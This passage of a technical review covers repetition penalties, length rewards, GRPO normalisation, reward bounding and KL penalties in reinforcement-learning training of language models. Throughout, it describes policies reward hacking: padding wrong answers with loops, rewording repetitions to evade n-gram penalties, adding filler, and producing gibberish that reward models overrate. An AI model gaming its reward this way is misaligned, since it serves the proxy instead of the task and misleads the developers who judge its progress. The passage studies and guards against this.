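A smooth cosine curve joins the two ends, and a response that reaches the limit gets −10. The aim was to encourage short solutions to problems the model could solve and longer thinking about those it could not. This stabilised response length and improved test scores.

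The model could also raise its reward without solving a problem, by making its wrong answer longer. Lengthening a wrong answer from a quarter of the length limit to three-quarters raises its reward from about −8.5 to −1.5. With enough training, the model began to lengthen its responses to hard problems by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which the researchers took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches.

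Their penalty works through each response from the beginning:

1. The program keeps a record of every 40-token sequence so far.
2. If the next 40-token sequence is already in the record, each of its tokens gets a reward of −0.05.
3. The program adds the sequence to the record and moves forward by one token.

The first copy of a passage costs nothing. Overlapping matches do not add up, so no token ever loses more than 0.05.

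Yeo and colleagues then compared two training runs with the same length reward, one with the repetition penalty and one without. The run with the repetition penalty produced shorter responses and scored higher on tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. With only one run of each kind, chance may account for some of the difference in scores. Both runs had a KL penalty with β = 0.01, which had not been enough to prevent the padding.

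The researchers noticed that the model padded more, and needed a stronger repetition penalty, when its accuracy was low. The numbers in their reward explain why. Suppose the model answers correctly with probability $p$, whatever the length. Going from very short responses to responses near the limit then changes the average reward by

$$10(1-p)-p=10-11p$$

This is a gain of 8.9 points at 10% accuracy and 4.5 points at 50%. The reward favours shorter responses only above 91% accuracy. A penalty that works on easy problems may therefore be too weak on hard ones. Yeo and colleagues suggest adjusting the penalty during training, but leave this to future work.

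### How far back the penalty should reach

Yeo and colleagues found that penalising the repeated tokens worked better than making a single deduction for the whole response. They explain that the model can learn more easily when it gets feedback where the repetition occurs.

Even with deductions for individual tokens, PPO normally passes each one back to everything earlier in the response. To limit this, the researchers gave each kind of reward its own discount factor γ, so that a reward $l$ tokens later counts only $\gamma^l$ as much. The credit for the token at position $t$ is then

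$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l}\big(\gamma_c^{\,l}\,r^{c}_{t+l}+\gamma_p^{\,l}\,r^{p}_{t+l}\big)-V_t$$

where $r^c$ is the reward for correctness and length, $r^p$ is the repetition penalty and $V_t$ is the value model's prediction.

If a loop has 1,000 penalised tokens, a token of sound reasoning 500 tokens before the loop loses 50 points with $\gamma_p=1$, 19 points with $\gamma_p=0.999$ and only 0.03 points with $\gamma_p=0.99$. With $\gamma_p=0.99$, the first penalised token still loses 5 points.

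The researchers tested these three values in shorter runs, with no discount on the correctness reward. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four tests.

| Repetition discount | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 50.4 | 3.5 | 20.6 | 32.4 |
| 1 | 55.7 | 5.0 | 25.7 | 34.5 |
| 0.999 | 58.0 | 4.6 | 26.0 | 36.5 |
| 0.99 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 24.5 | 33.3 |

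The middle value was best on three of the four tests. The most local penalty beat the undiscounted one on MATH-500 but did worse on the other three. These results modestly support a local penalty, since most of the gaps are only one or two points. They also suggest that 0.99, which the researchers used to compare results with and without the penalty, was not the best choice.

Discounting the correctness reward did much more harm. With both discount factors at 0.99, the score on MATH-500 fell to 47.9, below its level before reinforcement learning. Early steps towards a correct answer received almost no credit, and the model kept abandoning one approach for another.

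A strong discount also limits the total penalty. At −0.05 per token and $\gamma_p=0.99$, no token can lose more than 0.05/(1 − 0.99) = 5 points, however long the loop. But padding a wrong answer can earn 7 points from the length reward, as in the earlier example, so on a problem the model can't solve, starting a loop may still score higher than stopping. The deduction would have to exceed 0.07 per token to reverse this. Padding with text that doesn't repeat would score even higher, because it earns the same 7 points without any deduction.

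### A penalty that lowered accuracy

Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025), in *HAPO*, tried a repetition penalty in nearly the opposite situation. Their method trains reasoning models to be brief by giving extra reward to a correct answer shorter than any earlier correct answer to the same problem. They used GRPO to apply it to a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

In an additional experiment, they subtracted a repetition penalty from the reward: the number of tokens in repeated three-token sequences, divided by the length of the response. The penalty had a weight of 1.0 and no threshold. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

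| Test | Original model | HAPO | HAPO with repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 83.65 (2,066) | 79.08 (661) | 73.57 (404) |
| MATH500 | 79.15 (6,449) | 81.05 (2,978) | 73.05 (2,782) |
| AIME2024 (competition problems) | 29.38 (14,615) | 26.56 (8,171) | 17.71 (6,996) |

The penalty lowered accuracy by 5.5, 8.0 and 8.9 percentage points, which Huang and colleagues describe as drops of about 5%, 8% and 9%. Relative to the model trained without the penalty, accuracy fell by 7%, 10% and 33%. Their figures therefore understate the loss on the hardest test, where the penalised model solved a third fewer competition problems.

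The researchers suspect that the penalty was too strong, and suggest using longer sequences and a smaller weight. Their reward formula supports this suspicion. They designed it to give every correct answer at least 0.3 points and no wrong answer more than zero, but the repetition penalty can subtract up to one point, which breaks that guarantee. For example, a long, correct solution that earns 0.3 and has half of its tokens in repeated sequences ends up at −0.2. A short, wrong answer that starts at zero and has a tenth of its tokens in repeated sequences ends up at −0.1, so training favours the wrong answer.

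The small group size may have made things worse. The researchers sampled only two responses per problem, and with two rewards GRPO's rescaling keeps only their order, not the size of the gap between them. When two correct answers are about equally long, a slight difference in repetition can decide which one the model learns from, and the resulting update is as large as an ordinary one.

The penalty also had less padding to correct than in the work of Yeo and colleagues, whose length reward encouraged the model to pad wrong answers. HAPO's length reward already discouraged padding. The two results are compatible, since a penalty on long copied passages helped when the policy was padding its answers, and a strong penalty on three-token sequences hurt when the main reward already encouraged short answers. Neither study varied $n$ or the weight on its own, so we can't tell which of these differences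 mattered most.

### What n-gram penalties miss

A policy can avoid an n-gram penalty by rewording its repetitions. Yeo and colleagues print a sample from their run with both discounts at 0.99, in which the model repeats itself while working on a problem about a quadratic function. It begins one paragraph after another with "Wait" or "Alternatively" and gets no closer to a solution. The 40-token penalty was active in that run, but no 40-token sequence occurs twice in the sample.

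Repetition penalties also miss padding that uses new words. Adly, Samy and Fawzy (2025), in *Gazal-R1*, trained a 32-billion-parameter medical model with the same cosine length reward. They penalised repeated three-word sequences above a threshold to stop the model from repeating phrases for a higher score. Around step 526, the model nevertheless began to add meaningless filler, make logical errors and put double asterisks around nearly every word. The repetition score became erratic in the same period, so some of the filler probably did repeat, but the asterisks added no new repetition. The model recovered as training continued. Adly and colleagues credit their combination of rewards, though they had no comparison run without the repetition penalty. They had also removed the KL penalty, which might have discouraged the odd formatting.

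A penalty computed on one response at a time can't detect phrases that recur across responses. In one of Raychev and colleagues' runs, almost every story began with the same line, but each story contained it only once. A developer can catch this by counting n-grams across all the responses in a batch, preferably across different prompts, because responses to a single prompt naturally share names and facts.

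### What they punish by mistake

Mathematical solutions need repetition because they often carry an expression from one line to the next. The sample about the quadratic function states the equation p(p(x)) = x four times in a few short paragraphs. A penalty on three-token sequences would deduct reward for each restatement after the first, while the penalty on 40-token sequences deducts nothing for them. Part of HAPO's loss in accuracy may have come from discouraging the model from writing out its steps, although Huang and colleagues did not examine this.

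Code repeats even longer stretches. Ten tests for the same function may differ only in their input and expected output, so they can share sequences of 40 tokens or more. Songs and poems have refrains, legal documents reuse defined terms, and a user may ask the model to quote a passage twice.

One remedy is to leave formulas and code out of the count, but then a policy could repeat itself inside a code block without penalty. Another is to measure repetition in a good answer to the same prompt and penalise only the excess. This also handles refrains and requested repetition, but it requires reference answers. If a developer can use neither option, a large $n$ and a small weight for each token lead to the fewest mistakes, although the penalty then misses short repeated phrases.

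### Changing the main reward instead

Repetition can also fall without a penalty. *Rubric Curriculum RL* compared two rewards, neither of which had a repetition term, and repetition in the model's stories rose under one and fell under the other.

Under the reward that increased repetition, a judge gave each story a single score against a fixed list of criteria. Under the other reward, the judge was a frozen copy of the original model that compared stories in pairs, and a story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The training program also added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half of the total weight, so the target soon changed for a policy that had begun to exploit one criterion.

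The policy's entropy fell to 73% of its starting value with the fixed list but only to 93% with the changing one, and the paper links the loss of entropy to the rise in repetition. Professional annotators preferred the new method's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time, so reducing repetition did not lower quality. The paper gives the repetition index only for the complete method, so either the pairwise comparisons or the changing criteria could have caused the fall in repetition.

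## Combining the terms and monitoring the run

Many training runs combine several stabilising terms, often alongside rewards for format, length or language. Developers can add the terms up, let a serious fault cancel the reward, change the weights during training, or bound the learned reward so that it can't outweigh everything else. Each choice prevents one kind of failure and makes another more likely. GRPO also rescales the combined reward, which can turn a tiny penalty into a large one.

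### Adding the terms up

A weighted sum gives every response a graded score, so training can improve poor responses gradually. But a high score on one term can make up for a failure on another. Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026) call this constraint neglect in *RVPO*. If a reward model overrates a loop by two points and the repetition penalty can deduct at most 0.3, the loop still comes out at least 1.7 points ahead. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes the same problem in rewards based on written criteria, where a response can offset a deduction by adding material that meets other criteria.

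A developer can check for this before training by comparing the lowest score a good response can get with the highest score a bad one can get. The reward that Gurgurov, Röhr and colleagues (2026), in *ReasonXL*, used to teach two small open models to reason in German, Italian, Spanish or French passes this check. They fine-tuned the models on translated reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on 20,000 mathematics problems per language, with this reward:

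| Component | Range | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 or 1 | 1.0 |
| Target language | 0 to 1 | 0.2 |
| Format | 0 to 1 | 0.1 |
| Repetition | −1 to 0 | 0.3 |

In ReasonXL, a correct answer scores at least 0.7, even if it is in the wrong language and gets the worst possible repetition score, while a wrong answer scores at most 0.3. In HAPO, by contrast, the repetition penalty could make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one. ReasonXL's repetition component penalises short phrases repeated back to back, any token that makes up more than 15% of the response, and runs of four or more identical characters.

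The KL coefficient was zero, so no term kept the policy close to the fine-tuned model, but training still worked. Fine-tuning had lowered test scores for both models in every language, and reinforcement learning raised them again. The 3-billion-parameter model's German average fell from 63.5 to 55.8 after fine-tuning, then rose to 63.7 after reinforcement learning. Its Spanish average recovered less, falling from 66.0 to 62.5 and then rising to 63.0. By the end, both models always reasoned in the target language.

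Gurgurov and colleagues did not test this reward with each component removed in turn, and they say they did not tune the weights exhaustively. Their results show that a run without a KL penalty can succeed on checkable problems, but they do not show that the repetition component was necessary or that 0.3 is a good weight for it.

### Letting a fault cancel the reward

A veto prevents a policy from offsetting a serious fault with reward from other terms. *CARE* (2026), a method for training on written criteria, scores each hard constraint 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. It then multiplies the reward by all these scores, so a single violation reduces the reward to zero.

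Multiplying by zero would backfire with a reward model that also gives negative scores, because a response scoring −3 could raise its reward to zero by breaking a constraint. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) avoids this with a one-sided veto:

$$\bar z=z-v\max(z,0)$$

Here $z$ is the preference reward, and $v$ is 1 if a detector finds a known exploit and 0 otherwise. The veto removes a positive reward and leaves a negative one unchanged. Avoiding the exploit earns nothing extra, so the detector doesn't become another score for the policy to maximise.

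A milder version makes one reward depend on another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with one point for a correct mathematics answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length reward was much easier to earn, and reducing its weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Giving the length reward only to correct answers had a much clearer effect. With GRPO, it raised accuracy on AIME competition problems from 50.2% to 53.3% and the share of overlong answers from 2.1% to 29.2%.

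A veto gives no credit for partial improvement. If every response to a prompt contains the fault, they all score zero and give GRPO no learning signal. A false alarm also cancels the whole reward, so a veto on repeated three-token sequences would give zero to a correct solution that restates an equation. Vetoes therefore suit faults that a program can detect reliably and the policy can usually avoid, such as long exact loops. A graded penalty is safer for milder repetition.

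### Changing the weights during training

The best balance between terms may change as the policy learns. In the de-biasing study described earlier, Deng and Ji combined a fairness score with a score for the form of the answer. The form score was weighted 30% for relevance, 25% for length, 20% for not copying the prompt, 15% for fluency and 10% for avoiding repetition. They shifted the balance from form to fairness in three stages, and divided the total by the sum of the two weights to keep its scale constant.

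| Stage of training | Form weight | Fairness weight | Fairness share | Fluency share | Repetition share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 30% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 33% | 10% | 6.7% |
| Middle 40% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 50% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Last 30% | 0.8 | 1.4 | 64% | 5.5% | 3.6% |

This order lets the model learn well-formed answers before fairness dominates, but it weakens the protection against broken text late in training, when the policy has usually drifted furthest. In the last stage, going from no repetition to complete repetition lowers the reward by only 0.036 points. The policy can offset that by raising the fairness classifier's probability of "neutral" by about 0.06.

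Deng and Ji also multiplied each reward by a random factor with a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.05. If that spread is the standard deviation, the noise typically raises or lowers a reward of 0.8 by about 0.04, which is more than the whole repetition component in the last stage. The noise averages out over many responses, but it makes a weak signal slower to learn.

Deng and Ji report no ablation and no KL coefficient, so their results don't show whether the schedule helped.

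Changing the weights between stages also makes the reward curve misleading. An answer with a fairness score of 0.9 and a form score of 0.7 gets a reward of 0.77 in the first stage and 0.83 in the last. The reward therefore rises even if the policy hasn't changed.

### How GRPO magnifies a small penalty

GRPO's rescaled reward, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of a response. Suppose four answers to a prompt are all correct and earn 1 point each, minus repetition penalties of 0, 0, 0.02 and 0.06. The mean is 0.98 and the standard deviation is 0.0245, so the most repetitive answer has an advantage of (0.94 − 0.98)/0.0245 = −1.63. The table compares this group with one that contains a wrong answer.

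| Group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Four correct answers, two slightly repetitive | 1, 1, 0.98, 0.94 | 0.82, 0.82, 0, −1.63 |
| Three correct answers and one wrong | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.58, 0.58, 0.58, −1.73 |

Training discourages the slightly repetitive correct answer almost as strongly as the wrong one. Lowering the penalty's weight doesn't help when every answer in the group is correct. At a tenth of the weight, the rewards would be 1, 1, 0.998 and 0.994, and the advantages would be the same. The problem becomes more common as the policy improves, because more groups contain only correct answers.

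*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that offsetting rewards can have the same effect. Suppose a group contains only two answers, one earning 1 point for accuracy and 0 for brevity, the other 0 for accuracy and 0.98 for brevity. Their totals are nearly equal, but GRPO still gives them advantages of 1 and −1.

One remedy is to penalize repetition only above a threshold. If the threshold were high enough to spare all four correct answers, their rewards would be equal and their advantages zero. Another is to add a larger constant to the standard deviation. Training code usually adds a tiny one to avoid dividing by zero, but a constant of 0.1 would change the repetitive answer's advantage from −1.63 to −0.32 and the wrong answer's only from −1.73 to −1.41.

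Dropping the division altogether gives advantages of −0.04 and −0.75, which reflect the real difference in reward. Gurgurov and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, a variant that does this. But when Liu and colleagues dropped the division while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, the model produced the required format 0% of the time on average over five runs, compared with 76% for ordinary GRPO. The format reward ranged only from 0 to 1, while the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, so the model may have needed the division to magnify differences in format between otherwise equal answers. The same magnification makes a repetition penalty too strong, but it may help the model learn from a reward it would otherwise neglect.

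### Normalising each reward separately

Several papers from 2026 change how GRPO combines rewards. The method that Liu and colleagues propose, called GDPO, works in three steps:

1. Normalise each reward separately within the group.
2. Multiply each result by its weight and add them up.
3. Rescale the totals across the whole batch.

The weights have to come after the normalisation. Montero and colleagues note that normalising cancels any weight applied to a reward beforehand.

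The table shows what this does to a group of three correct answers and one wrong one. It leaves out the rescaling across the batch, which doesn't change the order.

| Answer | Repetition penalty | GRPO | Separate, equal weights | Separate, repetition weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 0.64 | 1.39 | 0.66 |
| Correct | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Correct | 0.06 | 0.50 | −1.06 | 0.41 |
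| Wrong | 0 | −1.73 | −0.92 | −1.65 |

With equal weights, separate normalisation ranks the most repetitive correct answer below the wrong one, because it counts a spread of 0.06 in repetition as much as the difference between right and wrong. A weight of 0.1 on repetition corrects the order. It also fixes the group of four correct answers, where it reduces the advantage of −1.63 to −0.16. A developer who switches to this method therefore needs to retune the weights.

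In the tool-calling task, GDPO raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 76.3% to 80.7%, and average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%. When the length reward was given only for correct answers, GDPO reached 57.7% accuracy on AIME with 12.3% of answers too long, compared with 53.3% and 29.2% for GRPO. All these rewards were rule-based. *Rubric Dropout* notes that GDPO is designed to give a more precise training signal, not to prevent reward hacking.

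A reward can still dominate because it varies in more groups. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that, under idealised separate normalisation, each reward's contribution to training is proportional to the share of groups in which it varies. Correctness doesn't vary in a group where the answers are all right or all wrong, but repetition nearly always varies a little, so even a small weight on repetition can add up across groups. The paper corrects for this by basing the weights on those shares. *DVAO* (2026) instead gives more weight to rewards that vary a lot within a group, which should reduce the influence of tiny differences in repetition.

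Montero and colleagues address compensation between rewards. After normalising each reward to a value $Z_j$, they combine the $M$ values with a soft minimum:

$$A=-\frac1k\ln\left(\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}e^{-kZ_j}\right)$$

When $k$ is close to zero, the combined score is close to the ordinary average of the values, and as $k$ grows it approaches the lowest value. A response with values of 2 and −2 has the same average as a response with two zeros. At $k=2$ its combined score is −1.65, so a good result on one reward no longer makes up for a bad result on the other.

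They tested this by training Qwen2.5 models on medical questions, each with 5 to 17 criteria. The table gives the 14-billion-parameter models' scores on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Best checkpoint | After 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with weighted criteria | 0.232 | 0.039 |
| GDPO | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Soft minimum | 0.254 | 0.217 |

All of these runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.04, but GRPO and GDPO still lost most of their gains. The soft minimum clearly reduced the decline, but the researchers chose $k$ using results on the same benchmark. Applying the criteria's priority weights after normalisation is simpler and may work just as well. In single runs with the 7-billion-parameter model, this change raised GDPO's final score from 0.026 to 0.213, compared with 0.204 for the soft minimum.

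A soft minimum also gives more influence to whichever reward has the lowest normalised score, even if that reward is unreliable. When Montero and colleagues replaced one criterion's verdicts with noise, its weight rose to 1.19 times an equal share with a soft minimum and 2.10 times with a strict minimum. A repetition score that varies only slightly could gain influence in the same way.

### Bounding the learned reward

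A bound limits how much any response can gain from the reward model. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, a study first released in 2025, compare the policy's response with a reference answer that the starting model wrote for the same prompt. The shaped reward is

$$r_{\text{shaped}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The reward model was trained with the same function σ, so the shaped reward is its estimate of the probability that people would prefer the policy's response to the reference answer. The shaped reward is 0.5 when the two score the same, and it never exceeds 1. With several reference answers, the researchers average the results.

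In the earlier example with four outputs, suppose B is the reference answer. The shaped rewards are then 0.73 for the good answer A, 0.50 for B, 0.27 for C and 0.999 for the gibberish output D. D's lead over A shrinks from 6 points to 0.27. With the shaped reward and β = 0.092, the best policy favours A over B as strongly as with the original reward and β = 0.4, but it produces gibberish only 0.005% of the time, compared with 90.3% under the original reward.

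Bounding the reward does not correct the reward model's ranking, so gibberish still has the highest reward and the best policy without a KL penalty would produce it. The bound also makes it harder to learn from real improvements at the top of the scale, because a response 5 points above the reference gets a reward of 0.993 and one 7 points above gets 0.999.

Fu and colleagues used PPO to train Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma2-2B on two collections of preference data, with about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 43,000 from HH-RLHF. DeepSeek-V3 judged the responses against those of the starting model. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for the models trained on UltraFeedback.

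| Reward | Best checkpoint | After one pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.5% | 0.1% |
| Clipped to a range around its running average | 70.6% | 0.0% |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 69.0% | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid relative to a reference answer | 69.4% | 70.8% |

The sigmoid did not improve the best checkpoint, but it kept the policy from collapsing afterwards. It also remained stable over two passes through the data, while rescaling did not. A single reference answer per prompt was enough, but a sigmoid without one did much worse. The policy trained on the original reward broke down completely. Asked for slides about computer chips in aerospace, it wrote of "captivating cosmic threads VELCRO-ing silicon's sacred architectural realm". A model trained on HH-RLHF failed more subtly. Asked to compare the prices of two trips, it praised Caribbean beaches in fluent prose and gave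 no prices in the printed sample.

These runs also had a weak KL penalty of β = 0.005. In a separate comparison using the original reward, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate and lowered the proxy reward. Capping the reward had a similar effect. The benchmark results don't include a run with the stronger penalty, so they don't show that the sigmoid beats a well-chosen β.

Part of the sigmoid's benefit may come from making the KL penalty relatively stronger. The sigmoid's slope is 1/4 for a response that scores the same as the reference, so a small gain in the original reward counts only a quarter as much, as if β were four times larger. For a response that scores 4 points above the reference, the slope is 0.018, equivalent to a β about 57 times larger. The KL penalty is therefore relatively strongest where the reward model's scores are highest and least reliable.

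Fu and colleagues argue that a bounded reward helps because it makes the value model in PPO easier to train. They prove an upper limit of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ on how much the total reward can vary, where γ is the discount on later rewards. Their runs used γ = 1, which makes the limit infinite, so the proof doesn't apply to them. With GRPO, which has no value model, they saw no reward hacking even with the original reward. Other researchers have seen it with GRPO, as earlier sections described, so going without a value model doesn't reliably prevent it.

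### Signals to watch

No single measurement detects every failure. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model using reward models that scored each reasoning step. With two existing kinds of reward model, the reward rose quickly, responses grew longer and repetition came close to its maximum, while accuracy fell. The paper's own reward model gave each step a score of zero or less, so padding couldn't add reward, and training stayed stable.

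A developer should log each component of the reward separately, because the total can rise while a component falls. Swift, an open-source training library, records the mean and standard deviation of each reward. It also records the share of groups in which all responses get the same total. A high share can be a sign that a veto is cancelling the other rewards.

KL divergence may be missing from the logs of the runs where monitoring it matters most. Swift records it only when β is above zero, and Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers another widely used library, describes leaving out the KL term as common practice. A developer training with β = 0 can still measure the divergence by running the reference model on a sample of responses every few hundred steps.

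Averages can also obscure problems. If a 500-token answer has 0.1 nats of KL divergence per token and the policy adds a 1,500-token loop at 0.02 nats per token, the average falls to 0.04 nats per token while the total rises from 50 nats to 80. In one of Liu and colleagues' GRPO runs, nearly all responses stayed within the length limit, but after about 400 steps the longest response in each batch grew sharply and correctness began to fall.

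The held-out judge should also use different criteria from the training reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges preferred the trained model's responses when they applied the training criteria, but the original model's when they compared the responses without those criteria. The criteria rewarded completeness more directly than they penalised wordiness, factual errors and irrelevance.

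When a signal looks wrong, the developer should return to a checkpoint from before the problem and change one term at a time. Gradient size can also be a warning sign, as the section on fluent text explains. The table lists the main signals, the most likely cause of each problem, and the first change to try.

| Signal | Sign of trouble | Likely cause | Term to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL per token | Keeps rising while the judge's score is flat | The policy is moving into text that the reward model can't judge | Raise β or bound the learned reward |
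| KL per token | Stays near zero while the reward hardly moves | The KL penalty is too strong | Lower β |
| Entropy | Falls fast, and responses become alike | The policy is settling on a few high-scoring responses | Raise β, or lower the weight of any likelihood reward |
| Entropy | Rises while the text becomes less coherent | The entropy bonus is too strong, or training is unstable | Lower the entropy bonus, then the learning rate |
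| Length | Average or maximum rises without better answers | Padding earns reward | Correct the length reward, then penalise repeated tokens |
| Length | Falls sharply along with quality | A likelihood reward or repetition penalty favours short answers | Normalise the likelihood reward for length, or allow more free repetition |
| Repetition score | Rises with the proxy reward | Loops earn more than the penalty deducts | Raise the repetition weight |
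| Repetition score | Falls towards zero while accuracy drops | The penalty is too strong, or GRPO is magnifying it | Allow more free repetition, and apply a smaller weight after normalisation |
| Proxy against held-out judge | The proxy rises while the judge's score falls | Overoptimisation | Stop earlier, raise β or bound the learned reward, then retrain the reward model |
| Sampled text | Gibberish, stray symbols or mixed languages | The policy has drifted too far from the reference model | Raise β, or add a reward for consistent language |
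| Sampled text | Fluent answers that flatter, evade the question or all open the same way | The reward model overrates a style | Correct the learned reward, since the stabilising terms barely penalise fluent text |

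## Why a small KL distance does not guarantee good behaviour

The KL divergence is an average over a policy's responses, so a rare response adds little to it, however bad the response is. A policy can therefore stay very close to its reference model and still get most of its proxy reward from rare responses that the proxy overrates.

Suppose the reference model writes a certain response one time in a billion. Training raises this to one time in a hundred and scales down every other response evenly. The divergence is

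$$0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{10^{-9}}+0.99\ln\frac{0.99}{1-10^{-9}}\approx0.161-0.010=0.151\text{ nats}$$

If ordinary responses score about 0 and the reward model gives this response 1,000, the average proxy reward rises by 10. At β = 0.1, the KL penalty subtracts only 0.015. A controller with a target of 6 nats would even lower β, because the KL distance is only 0.15 nats.

### How rare the highest scores have to be

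A score of 1,000 is extreme, so the danger depends on how quickly high scores become rare under the reference model. Throughout the table, the gain in average reward is 10, but the policy achieves it with higher and higher scores, produced less and less often. In one case, the reference model produces a response with score $s$ with probability $1/s^3$. In the other, the probability falls exponentially and matches the first case at a score of 1,000.

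| Score | How often the policy uses it | KL with probability 1/s³ | KL with exponential decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.151 | 0.151 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.199 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 0.206 |

If the probability falls as $1/s^3$, the KL divergence needed for the same gain approaches zero as $s$ grows, whereas it does not if the probability falls exponentially. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $s$ eventually falls more slowly than every exponential $e^{-as}$ with $a>0$. Other distributions, including bell curves, are light-tailed.

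Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, turn this into a theorem. Suppose the scores of the reference model's responses are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, and each score depends only on the finished text. Then for any level of proxy reward, however high, and any KL divergence above zero, however small, some policy exceeds that reward within that divergence. The proof builds such a policy:

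1. Choose a high threshold $s$. Raise the total probability of responses scoring above $s$ to $c/s$, and scale down the rest.
2. These responses score at least $s$, so they add at least about $c$ to the average.
3. The KL divergence is at most about $\frac{c}{s}\ln\frac{1}{F(s)}$, where $F(s)$ is the reference model's probability of exceeding $s$.
4. With a heavy tail, $\ln\frac{1}{F(s)}$ is less than $as$ for any $a>0$ once $s$ is large enough. The divergence is then below $ac$, which can be as small as one likes.

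The proxy reward can be written as the gold reward $V$ plus an error $X$. If the gold reward is light-tailed and the error causes the heavy tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the reference model must have almost the same average gold reward as that model. The average proxy reward can then rise without limit while quality barely changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

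Increasing β does not help when the reward has a heavy tail. The constant $Z$ in the formula for the best policy is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's responses, and with a heavy tail this average is infinite for every β. There is then no best policy, because for any policy another one scores higher.

### When the penalty does work

Kwa and colleagues also state a reassuring theorem. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed, the gold reward has no upper limit, and the proxy reward varies continuously, then the best policy's gold reward grows without limit as β falls towards zero.

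The formula for the best policy shows why independence matters. It multiplies each response's probability by $e^{(V+X)/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$. If $V$ and $X$ are independent, the two factors act separately, so the policy favours high-quality responses exactly as it would without the error. (This argument needs $Z$ to be finite for every β, which is true of bell curves but not of exponential tails.)

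Light-tailed error in the proxy does not guarantee a high gold reward if the error depends on the gold reward. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the gold reward follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for responses with a gold reward between −1 and 1, and is zero elsewhere. It averages zero at every level of gold reward, so the proxy looks unbiased. But the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from middling responses with large positive errors, and the typical gold reward of the selected responses never exceeds 1, however strong the selection.

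In language models, a reward model's error is probably not independent of the text's true quality, because the gibberish that the reward model overrates is also bad text. Kwa and colleagues suggest that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward fall even though reward models seem to have light tails.

### What reward models' tails look like

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used both to score 30,000 strings of 1,024 random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 2 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's text roughly followed a bell curve. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but Llama's text is closer to what a real reference model writes.

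Samples of this size are too small to reveal outputs with a probability of one in a billion, so the researchers also searched for token strings that Starling scores highly. The best string scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, and its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.019 points. At β = 0.1, the string would have to score more than 130 points above average for the gain in reward to exceed the KL penalty.

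These measurements suggest that catastrophic Goodhart was not a threat to those two models, but the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings. Better searches find worse errors, such as the gibberish described earlier that outscored GPT-5's answers by 16 points. If a policy produced that gibberish 1% of the time, its average score would still rise by only 0.16 points. The policy could therefore exploit the error at a small KL distance only if the gibberish is much more probable under the reference model than the string found for Starling.

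The heavy-tail theorem matters in language-model training only if extreme scores occur in text that the reference model writes with a small but not astronomically small probability, and if training finds that text. A model with a limited response length has finitely many responses and therefore a highest score, so its score distribution can resemble a heavy-tailed one only over some range. Kwa and colleagues expect that with a fixed β, reward and divergence will more likely both grow. They worry more about a fixed KL target, because a policy with limited KL divergence may gain more reward from a severe exploit than from better answers.

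Bounding the reward of each response removes the heavy tail. Fu and colleagues use a shaped reward that never exceeds 1, so an output used 1% of the time can add at most 0.01 to the average. Bounding the average reward instead would not work, because the policy could reach nearly the maximum through rare exploits and keep KL small by leaving everything else unchanged. Bounding has a drawback when the stakes really are extreme. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would learn to ignore huge gains and losses.

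### A reference model that imitates careful people

The reference model approximates the people whose text it learned from. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that a policy can be close to such a model but far from the people. Suppose careful people never take a certain harmful action, but the model that imitates them gives it a probability of 1%. The KL divergence from the people to the model is only 0.01 nats, so the model is a good imitator by the usual standard. A policy identical to the model has zero divergence from it, but its divergence from the people is infinite because it sometimes takes the harmful action.

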